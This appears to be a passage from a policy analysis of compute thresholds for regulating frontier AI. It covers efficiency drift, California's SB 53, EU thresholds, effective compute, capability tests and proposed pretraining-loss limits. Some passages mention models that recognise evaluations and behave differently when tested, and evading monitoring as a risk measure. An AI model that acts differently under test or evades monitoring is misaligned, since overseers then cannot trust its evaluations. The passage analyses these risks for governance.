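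It is too early to test a forecast for 2028. Epoch AI's itemised list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP dates from mid-2025, shortly after the forecast's starting point. Some later evidence suggests that developers have been slower to cross 10^26 FLOP than the growth in compute would imply. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it expected GPT-6 to reverse this. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

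Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, thinks the largest models, Fable and Mythos, took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He places some earlier Opus models below that level. If he is right, some models close to the best of 2026 fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California's SB 53, which covers only models above 10^26 FLOP. Better methods would then already have brought some leading models below the higher of the two thresholds, while growing budgets have put many models above the lower one.

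### When the gain depends on scale

The table assumes that each improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Davidson gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is 2.4-fold at 10^23 and 5.2-fold at 10^26. A capability that previously needed 10^25 FLOP, the EU's main threshold, would then need 2.5 × 10^24, and one that needed 10^26, California's threshold, would need 1.9 × 10^25. The higher threshold would have drifted further, so one correction factor would not suit both.

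Scale also affects which yearly rate belongs in the formula. In Davidson's invented example of a company that tripled its budget, the yearly gain was 3.3-fold, or 2.5-fold at a constant budget. The 3.3-fold gain applies to a capability that the old methods would need 10^26 FLOP to reach, and the 2.5-fold gain to one that would need 2.5 × 10^25. For a fixed capability that took the old methods 10^25 FLOP, extending the same curve gives a gain of only 2.1. The new requirement is therefore 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas using the 3.3-fold rate would give 3 × 10^24.

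The next invention would apply to this smaller run, where a gain that depends on scale would be even smaller. If much of the measured progress depends on scale, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls below the threshold more slowly than the table suggests. Leading developers, who can afford the largest runs, benefit more.

### The argument over compute thresholds

Some critics would abandon fixed compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for any fixed threshold to work, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another figure. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these effects appear far below either threshold. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which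 scale.

Hooker's examples include Llama-3 8B easily outperforming Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforming BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. These examples compare parameters rather than compute, so they are less damaging to compute thresholds than they look. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion, so the usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama. Llama had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. BLOOM trained on just 366 billion tokens and used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about half as much compute as Llama-3 8B.

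Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it rises with capability on average. They would use a threshold only to decide which models the authorities should hear about and examine more closely. The results of that examination, not training compute, would determine what safeguards a model needs.

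Hooker's evidence is strong against treating a model as safe because it is below the threshold, but weaker against using the threshold as a filter to decide which models get scrutiny. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, while a dangerous model below it may get no outside scrutiny. The second mistake is more serious, and drift of the kind in the table makes it more common. A filter can tolerate some drift if the threshold starts well below the level of concern, but it then covers many more models from the beginning.

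Reasoning models pose a separate problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that most planned laws assumed larger pretraining runs would remain the path to better models, just as companies were turning to models that reason when used. Epoch AI found that training for reasoning had grown much faster than pretraining. The EU and California count this later training towards their thresholds, but its growth has little effect on the total until it makes up a large share of a run's compute. Tripling it raises the total by 20% if it starts at 10% of the compute, and by 180% if it starts at 90%.

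The training compute total excludes the computation a model does while answering. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^16 to reason for 100,000 tokens, which may produce a far better answer.

### Scheduled revision

Lawmakers could keep a threshold based on a simple count of operations and revise it regularly. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first yearly report on SB 53's definitions. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department that writes the report must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour raw compute over test results, which exist only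 once there is a model to test.

Deciding how far to move a threshold, and in which direction, is harder than handling a sudden advance between two reviews. At a threefold yearly gain, even a twofold step from a new optimiser is smaller than the drift that a yearly review has to correct anyway. If California divided its threshold by three each year to follow a fixed capability, it would reach 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, which is below the 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP that the Apertus team used for an open research model.

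SB 53's revenue test would spare low-revenue developers the main duties, so a falling threshold is more practical in California than in the EU. Regular review also limits how long an error can last, but only if someone acts on the findings. The European Commission has not used its power to amend its threshold.

### Thresholds relative to the frontier

A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The number is stable because total compute and the largest run grow together in their forecast. If both quadruple, the same number of runs fall within a factor of ten of the largest.

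Such a rule keeps the regulator's workload manageable but does not hold the threshold at a fixed level of capability. Suppose the threshold rises 4.1-fold a year with the largest run, while the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Relative to the threshold, that compute then falls 12.3-fold a year. Even if a capability at first took the largest run in the world, and so ten times the threshold, a new model could reach it from below the threshold after about 11 months.

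A reply follows from the argument of Pilz, Heim and Brown. If leading companies meet new dangers first, a rule that always covers them lets governments see each danger early, and separate measures can deal with its spread. To apply the rule, governments would still need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. Grok 4 is the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a rival then finished a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 would no longer be covered.

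Hooker recommends a different moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released each year. This removes the dependence on one company's run, but the threshold then depends on which models are counted. The top 5% of 200 models is ten. If small developers release another 1,800, the top 5% becomes 100, although nothing has changed at the frontier.

### Effective compute

A threshold set in effective compute would correct for efficiency directly. If a training run used 4 × 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference, it would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cross a threshold of 10^25.

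AI companies have used this idea in their safety frameworks to decide when to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year required them after every twofold increase. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve threefold, these intervals are about seven, three and nine months respectively.

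A law that set its threshold in effective FLOP would need a multiplier that nobody can state with much confidence. A developer using Muon would cross a threshold of 10^25 effective FLOP with either 5 × 10^24 or 7.1 × 10^24 actual operations, depending on which experiment the regulator believed. The uncertainty is far larger for the whole training recipe. The developer also has the only data on its own methods, and an interest in reporting a small gain. Where gains grow with scale, an inexpensive test on small models could give too low a multiplier.

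A company that compares a new model with its previous one avoids much of this. It knows both recipes, the baseline is recent, and a moderate error only makes a test earlier or later. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI did not rely on effective compute alone. Anthropic added a time limit for improvements made after pretraining, first three months and later six, and from October 2024 it used automated capability tests to judge the fourfold increase. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its twofold trigger with a list of the kinds of model and release that need testing. The growth of reasoning training is one reason to make such changes.

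### Capability tests

To regulate dangerous capabilities, a regulator could test for them directly, regardless of how the developer produced them. A developer could then not avoid regulation by using a better optimiser to reach the same capabilities with less compute. Hooker proposes a risk index that combines several measures, so that a flaw in one matters less.

But a developer gets a test result only after the model exists, when someone could already steal or misuse it. A failed test may also mean only that the testers did not find the right prompt or tools, and some models can recognise that they are being tested. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage from Pachocki's essay in which he expects this awareness to increase.

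Heim and Koessler's filter partly addresses the objection about timing, because developers would know before training whether they had to test. It misses developers whose efficient methods keep them below the first threshold, so it works only as long as that threshold is low enough. It also doesn't address the problem of models that behave differently when tested.

### Limits on pretraining loss

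In November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. The proposal does not specify the first limit, but overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

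A limit on loss adjusts automatically to changes in training efficiency. If the limit is 0.70 and a new optimiser halves the operations needed to reach that loss, a developer meets the limit after half the training. Tenobrus, a METR commenter quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considers perplexity a much better basis than compute for this reason. Developers can also forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones, which is an advantage over capability tests.

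Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the slope that METR fitted to OpenAI's models since February 2026, or 2.7 years at the earlier slope. It would take between 2.5 and 17 times as much effective compute, assuming the same scaling exponents and guesses for the irreducible loss as in the earlier conversion of OpenAI's slopes.

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the reply, gives these figures, with scores from Anthropic's own capability index:

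| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

If Ivanov's results for open models carried over to a world with a limit, progress would slow to about half its former speed, and a ten-point gain on the Epoch index would take 17 months instead of nine. Ivanov notes that this slowdown may be better than none, and might even be the right amount. But the estimate comes from developers who were free to improve pretraining. If they could no longer do that, they would probably put more money and talent into the later stages.

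Kaplan lists that shift as another drawback, because relying more heavily on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Supporters of the proposal can reply that Pachocki wrote of perplexity and other measurements, so a second limit could cover later training, but nobody has yet specified one.

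The remaining drawback is that developers can manipulate the figure. Suppose a model would predict one token in every 100 with near certainty, but its developer makes it assign that token a probability of one in 1,000. The average loss rises by ln(1,000) / 100 = 0.069, more than the gap between 0.70 and 0.76, yet the model may be almost as useful as before. Davidmanheim agrees that such deliberate sabotage is easy but thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

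Differences in tokenizers create a similar problem without cheating. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.76 per token, and an equally good model splits the same text into 30% more tokens. The second model's loss is then 0.58, so a rule against losses below 0.70 would stop only the second. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy and that they had not proposed an exact rule.

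The test text is harder to settle because each company now uses its own private code. A common text would make the losses comparable, but someone independent would have to keep it out of every company's training data and run the tests. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier and that Kaplan raises the possibility of placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Kaplan would also track several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

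Research into better methods could continue even under a well-measured limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, warns that efficiency gains would keep accumulating during a pause. If efficiency tripled each year, developers would have methods nine times as efficient after two years at the limit, ready to use as soon as the limit was lifted or someone stole them. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute, which would also slow research if they covered experiments.

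A cap on individual training runs would bring back the original drift. backslashN concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that agreements based on monitoring compute are in trouble, because dangerous models may soon need less compute than such agreements would track. Nesov is less pessimistic. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods introduced since are about three times as efficient. If so, a new model of the same level would still need about 10^26 FLOP, but a cap at that number would no longer prevent it.
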